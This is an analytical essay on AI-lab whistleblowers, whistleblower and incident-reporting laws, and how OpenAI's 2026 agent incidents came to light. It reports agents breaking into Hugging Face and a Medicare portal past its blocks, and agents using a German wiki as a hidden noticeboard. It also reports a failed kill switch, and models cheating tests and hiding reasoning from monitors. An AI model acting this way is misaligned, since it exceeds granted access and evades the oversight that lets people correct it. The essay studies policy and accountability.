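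Coxon didn't allege a safety gap. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, but feared that pressure to move fast could make teams skip steps. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he called the safety work inadequate, not fake. He also said private companies should not make this decision alone.

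Coxon's most checkable claim was about what his colleagues believe, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, responded. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to The Standard's *'They're playing with our lives'*, he also called the risk from current models low, an assessment that agrees with Anthropic's own risk report.

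Hubinger's reply therefore didn't expose a false statement. It didn't fully confirm Coxon's claim either, because "the next decade" runs well past 2030, and one person's estimate is weak evidence of how many others share it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but a short sentence from three chief executives is easier to ignore than a specific number from the person in charge of the problem. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, as quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

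Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Later that week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people at the meeting. Amodei published an essay the same week calling for slower progress.

Benton explained his departure three days after Coxon's post. He had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier and was about to join METR. He praised many of his former colleagues and blamed competition for pushing every company to invest too little in safety. He also wrote that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck. That claim could be tested against the company's records of near misses, and Benton wants companies to report more near misses.

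Josh Engels, who had left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR, posted his reasons that weekend. The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "terrifying chance" of immense harm from AI within five years, though he admitted he didn't know the exact probability. He said he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind, and his warning was about the whole field. Benton and Engels both moved to jobs that include examining developers, so they may later be able to publish, with a mandate, the kind of evidence their statements lacked.

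### Claims that someone could check

Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI is a useful comparison. Leike, who led a team working on how to control AI smarter than people, left in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", meaning computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, as Transformer pointed out, so anyone with the records could check whether the team received it. Fortune later reported that the team never got its share. If so, OpenAI broke its commitment, and Leike's complaint helped reporters find that out.

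Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, came close to this two days after Sharma resigned. OpenAI was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT, and said it would label them and not let them influence the chatbot's answers. In a New York Times essay, Hitzig said people had entrusted ChatGPT with an "archive of human candor", and worried that the company would soon abandon its promises for the money. Anyone can look for the labels, and researchers could test whether answers favour advertisers. Her warning identified a promise worth monitoring, but she was predicting a breach, so OpenAI could fairly reply that it hadn't broken the promise.

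David Robinson made more concrete accusations in October, in an Atlantic essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen its safety reports for twelve major launches. He criticised OpenAI for releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards as problems emerged. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) lists two of his examples, the Hugging Face break-in and a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague who had experience making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

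OpenAI could rebut that last claim by pointing to a few such people, and it would have records of the kill switch, but its public reply addressed neither point. A spokesperson said the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. One failed kill switch makes this assurance look overstated, though it doesn't refute it.

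Current OpenAI employees disagreed publicly about Robinson's essay. Joshua Achiam called the core of the critique "substantial and correct", while another employee, who posts as roon, defended releasing models and learning from their use, calling the practice a massive success. Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the speed of work made this nearly impossible.

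Of the people who left in 2026, Robinson fits Davis's theory best, because he oversaw the documents the public used to judge OpenAI's safety. But he accused the company more of carelessness than of deceit. Someone in his position could say with unusual authority which, if any, of the twelve reports were misleading. To say that one was misleading would be a much more serious charge.

### Two dozen unnamed sources

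On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about models the companies hadn't released. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources had two main technical concerns. One was that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing tests, may teach them to cheat. The other was that models increasingly hide their reasoning, and the most advanced ones sometimes give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the companies could fix these problems, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

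Employees also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were and feared that they would put profit ahead of safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

The claim about hidden reasoning is specific enough for someone with access to check, and METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to. Readers of the coverage can't, because they don't know which models or tests the sources meant. The number of sources is also less reassuring than it looks, because some of the two dozen may have been repeating the same few observations. The Irish Times reported in September that staff at several companies had been discussing these worries in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners.

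The accusation about profit is weaker still, because it is a guess about what executives will do, and the executives can't directly answer the people making it. Bok's worry about anonymous accusers applies here, but staff who had seen three OpenAI colleagues lose their jobs a few weeks earlier had an obvious reason to withhold their names.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that a model can be dangerous even if the company never releases it, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold releases despite the expense. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. In the coverage, neither company disputes the claim that its models hide their reasoning. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, said the American people deserved to hear from these employees directly. If the employees testified to Congress,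 lawmakers could ask them which model and test were involved, and when.

### "Who appointed you?"

All these people decided for themselves that the public should hear from them, which leaves them open to Sagar's objection that nobody authorised them. The objection is weak against someone who gives an opinion, since Engels needs no more authority than any other citizen to say he is frightened. It is harder to answer when an insider reveals something she promised to keep secret.

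The philosopher Candice Delmas takes the objection seriously but still accepts some unauthorised disclosures. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), Delmas describes leaking state secrets as a kind of political vigilantism. A vigilante who punishes a criminal takes over a job that belongs to the courts, and a leaker takes over the job of deciding what the state may keep secret, in order to challenge how officials use their power. On this view, there is something wrong with leaking even when it is justified.

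Delmas accepts leaking on two conditions. The information must be something the public ought to know and debate, such as serious government wrongdoing, and the leaker must act with restraint. That would include limiting what she releases, and to whom, to do as little damage as possible.

The objection is weaker when the secrets belong to a company. Voters choose a government, and legislators and courts can review at least some of its secrets. Voters don't choose a developer's executives, so an employee who overrides their decision about how much risk everyone else should run takes less away from the public. But she has no mandate either, and she could be wrong about what the public needs to hear.

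Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that when many people can each take the same step alone, someone is likely to take it even if most of them rightly judge it a mistake. Suppose twenty employees know how to defeat a model's biological safeguards, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the public should have the details. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). They would do better to agree that none will publish unless several others think it wise.

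This is a strong argument for restraint with dangerous details, but a weaker one for silence about the forty sessions. If only three people know the count, the same calculation gives 14%, and a mistake would do limited damage because the company could publish the correct number. Fear of dismissal also keeps people quiet about gaps that ought to come out. If twenty employees know of such a gap and each has only a 2% chance of speaking, it will stay hidden about two times in three.

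Delmas's conditions probably allow the tester to reveal the number of sessions but not the logs, as the Strasbourg court's criteria do. Unlike the plant worker, she has no excuse for skipping all the other steps, because forty clean sessions don't suggest that anyone is in immediate danger, and she has time to ask the company for a correction. If she doesn't ask, she treats the company a little unfairly, but the public still gets a more accurate account of the test.

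## Whether the law protects the disclosures that matter

The employees who signed the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower law didn't cover dangers that broke no law. If that is still true, an insider who finds a safety gap may have no safe way to report it, even to an official. She has less reason to go to a newspaper first if the law now protects her when she goes to a regulator.

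Whistleblower laws prohibit employers from punishing certain people for telling certain recipients about certain subjects. An insider can be left unprotected if her job, the person she tells or the problem she reports falls outside the law. Even if she wins her case, she can receive too little compensation.

| Law | Who has protection | For telling whom | About what | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
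| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | A violation of any law or regulation | Damages, a civil penalty and legal fees |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage serious risks | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a fellow risk employee who can investigate | A violation of SB 53, or a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | Court orders and legal fees |
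| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A supervisor or a public body | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reinstatement, back pay and other damages |
| EU whistleblower directive, for the AI Act since August 2026 | People who learned of the breach through work | The company, an authority and in some cases the public | A breach of the AI Act | Set by each country |
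| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill in Congress) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | An agency, Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can act | A violation of federal law, an unaddressed danger, or a security lapse | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

### California's two laws

According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies, most of whom work in the state. It covers an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a violation of the law, even if reporting problems is part of her job. Otherwise, a company could argue that a tester who reported a failed test was unprotected because she was only doing her job.

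Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code did little to protect someone who reported a broken safety commitment until SB 53 made large developers' safety frameworks binding. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, explains that any employee in California can now report such a breach, or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, under that section. An accountant who notices a breach has the same protection as a safety tester. SB 53 has probably done more for whistleblowers by making the frameworks binding than through its own whistleblower clause.

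SB 53's whistleblower clause covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks. They may report a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human involvement, or escaping control.

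In the text of SB 53 that Kodama and Chen quote, this threshold is one of two alternatives, and an employee who reports a violation doesn't have to show that anyone is in danger. The threshold matters to an employee who sees a danger but can't point to a broken rule. Critics sometimes describe it as if it applied to every report, as Sayidali and colleagues do when they say that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above it. Two whistleblower lawyers make the same complaint in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026).

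SB 53 also forbids developers to make or enforce any contract that would stop risk staff from making these reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

The lawyers' complaint about remedies is stronger. They point out that SB 53, unlike other whistleblower laws in California, doesn't expressly let an employee recover lost earnings or compensation for distress. If she reported a violation, she can claim damages under section 1102.5 instead. If she reported only a danger, she may have to rely on judge-made rules against firing people for reasons contrary to public policy, and LawAI notes that it is hard to predict how a court will apply those. So an employee who reports a serious danger may have a weaker claim to compensation than one who reports a violation.

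### Danger without a violation

Protection under most whistleblower laws depends on whether the employer broke a rule. LawAI gives an example of the resulting gap. Suppose tests show that a model can, after a little jailbreaking, give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and a tester tells the government. If the release broke no law, section 1102.5 doesn't protect her.

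A standard of "substantial and specific danger" would protect the disclosures that matter, because it concerns what might happen rather than which rule forbids it. Congress has used the phrase for decades in the law that protects federal civil servants. New York applies it to private employers, and Illinois has a similar rule for all employees in the state. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts haven't read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe. In cases brought by federal employees, judges consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be, so a vague fear isn't enough.

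SB 53 uses almost the same words but ties them to its definition of catastrophic risk. LawAI, writing about an earlier draft with a threshold of 100 people, imagined a model that gives excellent instructions for building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. California later halved the threshold but kept a closed list of dangers that still doesn't include conventional explosives. An employee in New York or Illinois could report that model as a danger, while an employee in San Francisco would need to find a violation.

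The difference also matters in less extreme cases. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in. They would have had trouble showing that it threatened fifty lives or a billion dollars. Unless OpenAI's framework promised the monitoring they wanted, they may also have had no violation to report. Under the broader standard, they would have needed only a reasonable belief that the lapse posed a substantial and specific danger to the public.

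An employee can check whether her company kept a promise, but under a standard based on danger she has to guess whether a judge will find the danger specific enough. A standard based only on danger would also miss many safety gaps, because a developer can mislead the public about a model that turns out to be harmless. A good law needs both a test for danger and a test for whether the company did what it promised.

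New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but requires more detailed safety frameworks. The state's general labour law will then protect employees who report a breach of the Act as well as those who report a danger. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, though not if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious.

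The European Union has gone further in some respects. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the European AI Office, which enforces the rules on the most capable models, takes reports through an online tool. The directive also protects volunteers, self-employed contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers. But it doesn't cover dangers that break no rule, and Kodama and Chen say that employees can enforce it only if EU law governs their contracts, which would exclude most staff of American developers.

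### The bills in Congress

No federal statute protects private employees who report dangerous AI. The leading proposal is the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It covers reports about three things:

- a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI;
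- a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system.

Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, if she had no decision after 180 days, take the case to a jury in federal court. The burden of proof comes from the law on airline whistleblowers. She would have to show only that her report contributed to the punishment, and the company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. No contract could waive these rights, and the company couldn't force her into private arbitration first.

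The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has broad support but has not come to a vote. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, announced that 22 groups had written to the committee responsible for the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

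Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also offered nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Kasanmascheff (2026) reported in late November, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, that lawmakers still hoped to finish that bill by the end of the year. The amendment will become law only if it reaches the final text. Otherwise the sponsors must start again when a new Congress meets in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers. The protections have sponsors in both parties, so they could survive the change.

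The third proposal has fared worse. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026). One section protected AI whistleblowers and used the categories of disclosure in the law on federal civil servants, which include substantial and specific dangers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office described it more narrowly, as protection for reporting violations of federal AI law. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July. Trahan's office also published a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of that bill, and none of the nine sections it describes protects whistleblowers.

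As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have replaced state rules on how developers report catastrophic risk, including those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with a federal duty to publish a framework and follow it. Section 1102.5 would still have protected a California employee who reported a breach, because it covers federal law as well. But an employee in a state without a similar law would have had no protection for reporting a breach of the new federal rule. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would generally let states enforce laws at least as protective as the federal one, Kasanmascheff reported.

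### Agreements that silence people without binding them

Employees may not know when they have a legal right to report a safety gap. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The office found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

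Exit agreements can strongly deter disclosure, even by employees who take legal advice. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement. Suppose an employee with the same amount at stake has signed, and a lawyer tells her there is a 90% chance that a court would refuse to enforce the agreement. Speaking out would carry an expected loss of nearly $200,000, before legal fees. If she never asks a lawyer and assumes the agreement is enforceable, she expects to lose the full amount.

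A law that only lets courts cancel such an agreement does little about this, because the company loses nothing by writing the clause, which keeps most people quiet in the meantime. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addresses the problem with Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to hinder people from reporting possible securities violations to the commission. The SEC can fine a company for imposing the agreement even if the agreement never silenced anyone. It brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 fiscal year, including one with an $18 million penalty.

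In 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that OpenAI's staff agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations and required staff to get the company's approval before telling federal authorities anything. Luskin (2025), in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, adds that the agreements allegedly made workers give up rewards for whistleblowing. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

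The rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it wouldn't apply to an agreement that kept an employee from warning a health agency about a biological risk. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to write a similar rule for AI. SB 53 comes close, because it forbids a developer even to make a contract that blocks protected reports by risk staff. But the law's fines of up to $1 million are for other breaches, such as failing to follow a safety framework, so a company that silences a tester risks less than one that cuts short the tests its framework requires.

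Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity from trade secret liability when they reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The number of sessions is almost certainly not a trade secret. But an employee who wanted to explain a dangerous training method that broke no law could not rely on this immunity, even if she told only the government.

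### People whom the laws miss

The Senate bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. An unpaid researcher who tests a model has no employer under this definition, so the developer could close his account without breaking the proposed law. Sayidali and colleagues think this is a step backwards from the SEC's reward programme, which has long paid outsiders for information.

Outside evaluators' staff don't work for the AI companies they evaluate, so a law against retaliation by employers doesn't stop those companies from retaliating. For example, it doesn't stop Anthropic or OpenAI from ending METR's access. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend protecting both organisations that assess serious AI risks and their employees. They also suggest that laws refer to "persons" instead of "individuals", since in American law a person can be an organisation.

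Employees with unsold shares have protection, but it may not cover the shares themselves, which they would most hate to lose. Staff at a private company often can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, so it can punish them without touching their salaries. Neither Grassley's bill nor the defence amendment expressly treats taking back shares as retaliation, and Sayidali and colleagues want one sentence added to settle the point. Ganz and Koch think existing case law probably lets employees recover lost shares, but agree that the law should be explicit.

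Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median yearly pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000, roughly half of it in shares. If Anthropic unlawfully fired an engineer on that pay and she was out of work for a year, a court that doubled only her salary would award her about $557,000, the same as she would have earned. The doubling is supposed to penalise the company, but here it would only make up for the shares she lost.

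Many employees at these companies need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the United States, so someone who loses her job could have to leave before a court hears her case. Ganz and Koch propose letting such employees stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that what they reported happened.

### The forty sessions under each law

In the constructed case, suppose the developer is based in California and large enough for SB 53 to make its framework binding.

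| Discloser | California law today | The Senate bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee who ran the tests | Protected if she tells an official, a superior or a colleague who can investigate | Uncertain, because no federal law required the hundred sessions |
| Contracted evaluator's staff | Protected against the evaluator, but not against the developer | Also protected only against the evaluator, and with the same uncertainty |
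| Independent researcher | No protection, but no promise of secrecy either | No protection |

The employee can tell the attorney general that the company ran forty sessions after promising a hundred, and that the model report misdescribes this. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its framework, but she doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. Because the standard is reasonable cause, she would probably keep her protection even if another team had run the other sixty sessions and she had no way of knowing.

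The Senate bill has stronger remedies but fits her complaint less well, because forty clean sessions are weak evidence of a specific danger. She could argue that the misleading sentence was a deceptive business practice, which the Federal Trade Commission polices, or that it defrauded investors. Either argument requires the sentence to have mattered to customers or shareholders. If the company is publicly traded, as Anthropic has been since November, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects employees who report fraud against shareholders.

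Another bill may suit her better. According to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Jan Schakowsky's office, it would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. The three sponsors introduced it in October.

Her position changes if one of the forty sessions produced detailed help with a weapon and the company ignored it. The Senate bill describes that kind of failure to respond to a danger, so she would no longer need to identify a promise the company broke. SB 53 would probably protect her too, since its list includes biological weapons.

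The evaluator's employee could also report the count to the attorney general, and section 1102.5 should stop the evaluator from dismissing her for it. The developer could still cancel the evaluator's access or sue over the confidentiality agreement, although courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against people who report wrongdoing to the authorities. The FRONTIER Act would help her more than a whistleblower law would, even though it offers her no protection. It would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, which would have to describe material departures from the framework. An evaluator hired as the auditor would have to report the missing sixty sessions.

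The independent researcher can send his calculation to the attorney general or post it online, but no whistleblower law would help him if the developer closed his account in retaliation.

### Speaking to the press

None of the American laws or bills in the table protects an employee who goes to a journalist. The Bloomberg Government article says that SB 53 bans agreements barring employees from "speaking publicly", but the clause covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. After the OpenAI dismissals, Charlie Bullock of LawAI also read the law as limited to those reports.

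Ganz and Koch slightly overstate the case when they call protection for public disclosure unprecedented in the United States. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter that his agency planned to take marshals off certain overnight flights. The law on federal civil servants can protect disclosures to the press, including warnings of danger, when no statute forbids them. The draft Great American AI Act borrowed that law's categories of wrongdoing, but its drafters chose to protect AI employees only when they report to officials, Congress or people inside the company.

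European law protects some public disclosures, within the limits of Article 15 of the directive. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may add a little protection. Its signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise not to retaliate against anyone "publishing or providing information" about serious risks to the authorities. It is unclear whether "publishing" covers a newspaper article or only disclosures to the authorities, so employees can't count on the Code to protect them if they go to the press.

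Lawmakers have a reasonable motive for not protecting disclosures to the press. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and could help hostile governments copy dangerous capabilities. But a law could protect an employee who discloses that a promised test never happened without protecting one who discloses how a model works. Ganz and Koch propose a narrower exception, for imminent and material dangers to public health and safety. The forty sessions wouldn't qualify, so even under their proposal the tester would have to go to an official first.

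### What a first case would decide

California law now protects insiders who report a large developer's broken promises to officials, so the argument that they have no option but to go public is much weaker than it was in 2024. That argument still has force for employees of smaller developers, for those who see a danger that breaks no rule, and for outside testers. It is harder to know how well reporting to officials works in practice.

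A contested retaliation case under SB 53 would resolve some of these questions. Many framework commitments are vague, so a court would have to decide whether the law protects an employee whose reading of a commitment differs from the company's. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed in this way over GPT-5.3-Codex. An employee who shared the Midas Project's reading could probably show reasonable cause, since OpenAI called the wording ambiguous.

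If the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October sued, a judge might have to decide whether their internal arguments for keeping models monitorable reported a danger or a broken commitment, or only addressed research policy. A report of a danger or broken commitment could be protected, and California presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report that section 1102.5 covers. OpenAI could then try to prove that it had an independent reason. If the judge saw only an argument about research policy, the researchers would have no protected report. Either way, their conversations with Ryan Greenblatt would be hard to defend on this ground, because neither California law lists outside safety researchers among the people an employee may tell.

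From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports made under SB 53 by employees who work on risk, which should provide some evidence of how well the law works without a lawsuit. A low number could mean that there was little to report or that people were afraid to report it, so the summary would be more useful if it also showed how many reports led the state to act. Insiders deciding whether to go to an official or a journalist need to know whether officials act on the reports they receive.

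## Whether incident reporting brings gaps out without outsiders

An insider has less reason to go public about a failure if her company will soon have to report it anyway. Incident reports, which are notices that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, could disclose such failures. The law requires some of these reports, and developers make others voluntarily. During 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing got into other organisations' systems several times, and enough dates are now public to check how well reporting worked.

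### What developers must report, and to whom

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, the report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The California Legislature also let members of the public report incidents to the same office, so the owner of a website overrun by agents could file a report.

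The public won't see these reports. But the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission has had the power to enforce this since 2 August 2026, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The Code of Practice adds deadlines for the companies that signed it: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports also go to officials, not the public, according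 to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

Both sets of rules leave out a great deal. Fisher Phillips lists "loss of control" among the incidents California wants reported, but under SB 53 it counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The European law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* (2026).

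The developer judges these questions first. In its May framework, OpenAI says that it analyses each incident to decide whether the law requires a report. If it decides that no report is required, officials may never learn that the question arose.

The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident. An analysis for the California State Assembly counts the 15 days from the incident itself, but the enacted law counts from discovery, and the European Code does much the same. This is fair to a company that finds a problem late, but it means a company that doesn't look for problems has no deadlines to meet.

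Neither law would reveal the forty test sessions in the constructed case, because there was no incident to report. Incident reporting can at best replace outsiders for one of the three forms of safety gap.

### Who spoke first

The table gives the main incidents involving OpenAI's agents that came to light between July and September 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the victim knew | When the public knew | Who spoke first |
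| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | From about 10 July | 20 July, though a team saw early signs in late May | By 16 July | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face |
| DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers | 11 May to 2 July | Some weeks before 4 September | Unclear | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| RubyGems, a software registry | May | Unclear | Unclear | 11 September | Outside researchers |
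| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September | OpenAI to the agency, the prime minister to the public |
| United States government websites | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Around 25 September | Unclear |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in soon after working out what had happened. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert on 19 July led the company to its own agents, it linked them to Hugging Face the next day, and it went public the day after. But Hugging Face had already announced the breach on 16 July and contacted the FBI, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) says that OpenAI learned of the hack only when Hugging Face told it weeks later. That doesn't match OpenAI's account, and the break-in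 happened only about ten days before 20 July, when OpenAI says it made the link.

OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and testing resumed. Incident reporting depends on the people who see a problem telling the people who file reports, and at OpenAI that step failed for about six weeks.

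In the German case, thousands of agents had used a little-visited wiki as a noticeboard, making 14,666 edits by Infobae's count. Two outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised AI activity. OpenAI officials had learned of the edits weeks earlier and kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face, according to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries a Reuters report. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false.

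It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the European Union. On 7 September a Commission spokesperson said that the company had sent a report about it, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. On 18 September Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported Hugging Face but not the wiki or RubyGems. The spokesperson's quoted words mention only "an incident report" from OpenAI, so he may have meant the one on Hugging Face. Because these reports are confidential, readers can't check, and a company can get credit for a report it never made or blame for omitting one it did make.

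In the Australian case, OpenAI told the victim about the breach, and no outsider seems to have forced it to. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got past the portal's blocks and read non-public files, though OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs events from documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to tell the agency that runs Medicare.

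OpenAI emailed its report to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for a day and a half. An outside researcher who finds a flaw could reasonably do the same, but OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already used the flaw. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts".

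The Australian government then took two weeks to tell the public. Meanwhile, the Medicare agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A victim may want this to gain time to secure its systems, and the agency did take the portal offline, but a victim may also want to avoid embarrassment. Victims can't always be relied on to speak up when developers don't. Hugging Face announced its breach promptly, but the Australian government tried to control the timing.

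Much less is public about the American government websites. Koch and two co-authors mention them in their criticism of OpenAI, citing a New York Times story from 25 September, but they don't give dates for the events or for OpenAI's discovery of them.

OpenAI was not the first to tell the public about any incident in the table for which the order is known. This pattern overstates the case against the company, because incidents that outsiders expose get much more prominent news coverage than ones a company announces itself.

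### OpenAI's nineteen cases

OpenAI said it kept quiet about the wiki because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already described, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The resemblance is a weak excuse, because readers who know that agents sometimes misuse message boards inside OpenAI still don't know that thousands of them did so on somebody else's website. The company had a better argument when it said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misbehaviour that falls short of a breach. The Next Web agrees that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the European categories cleanly.

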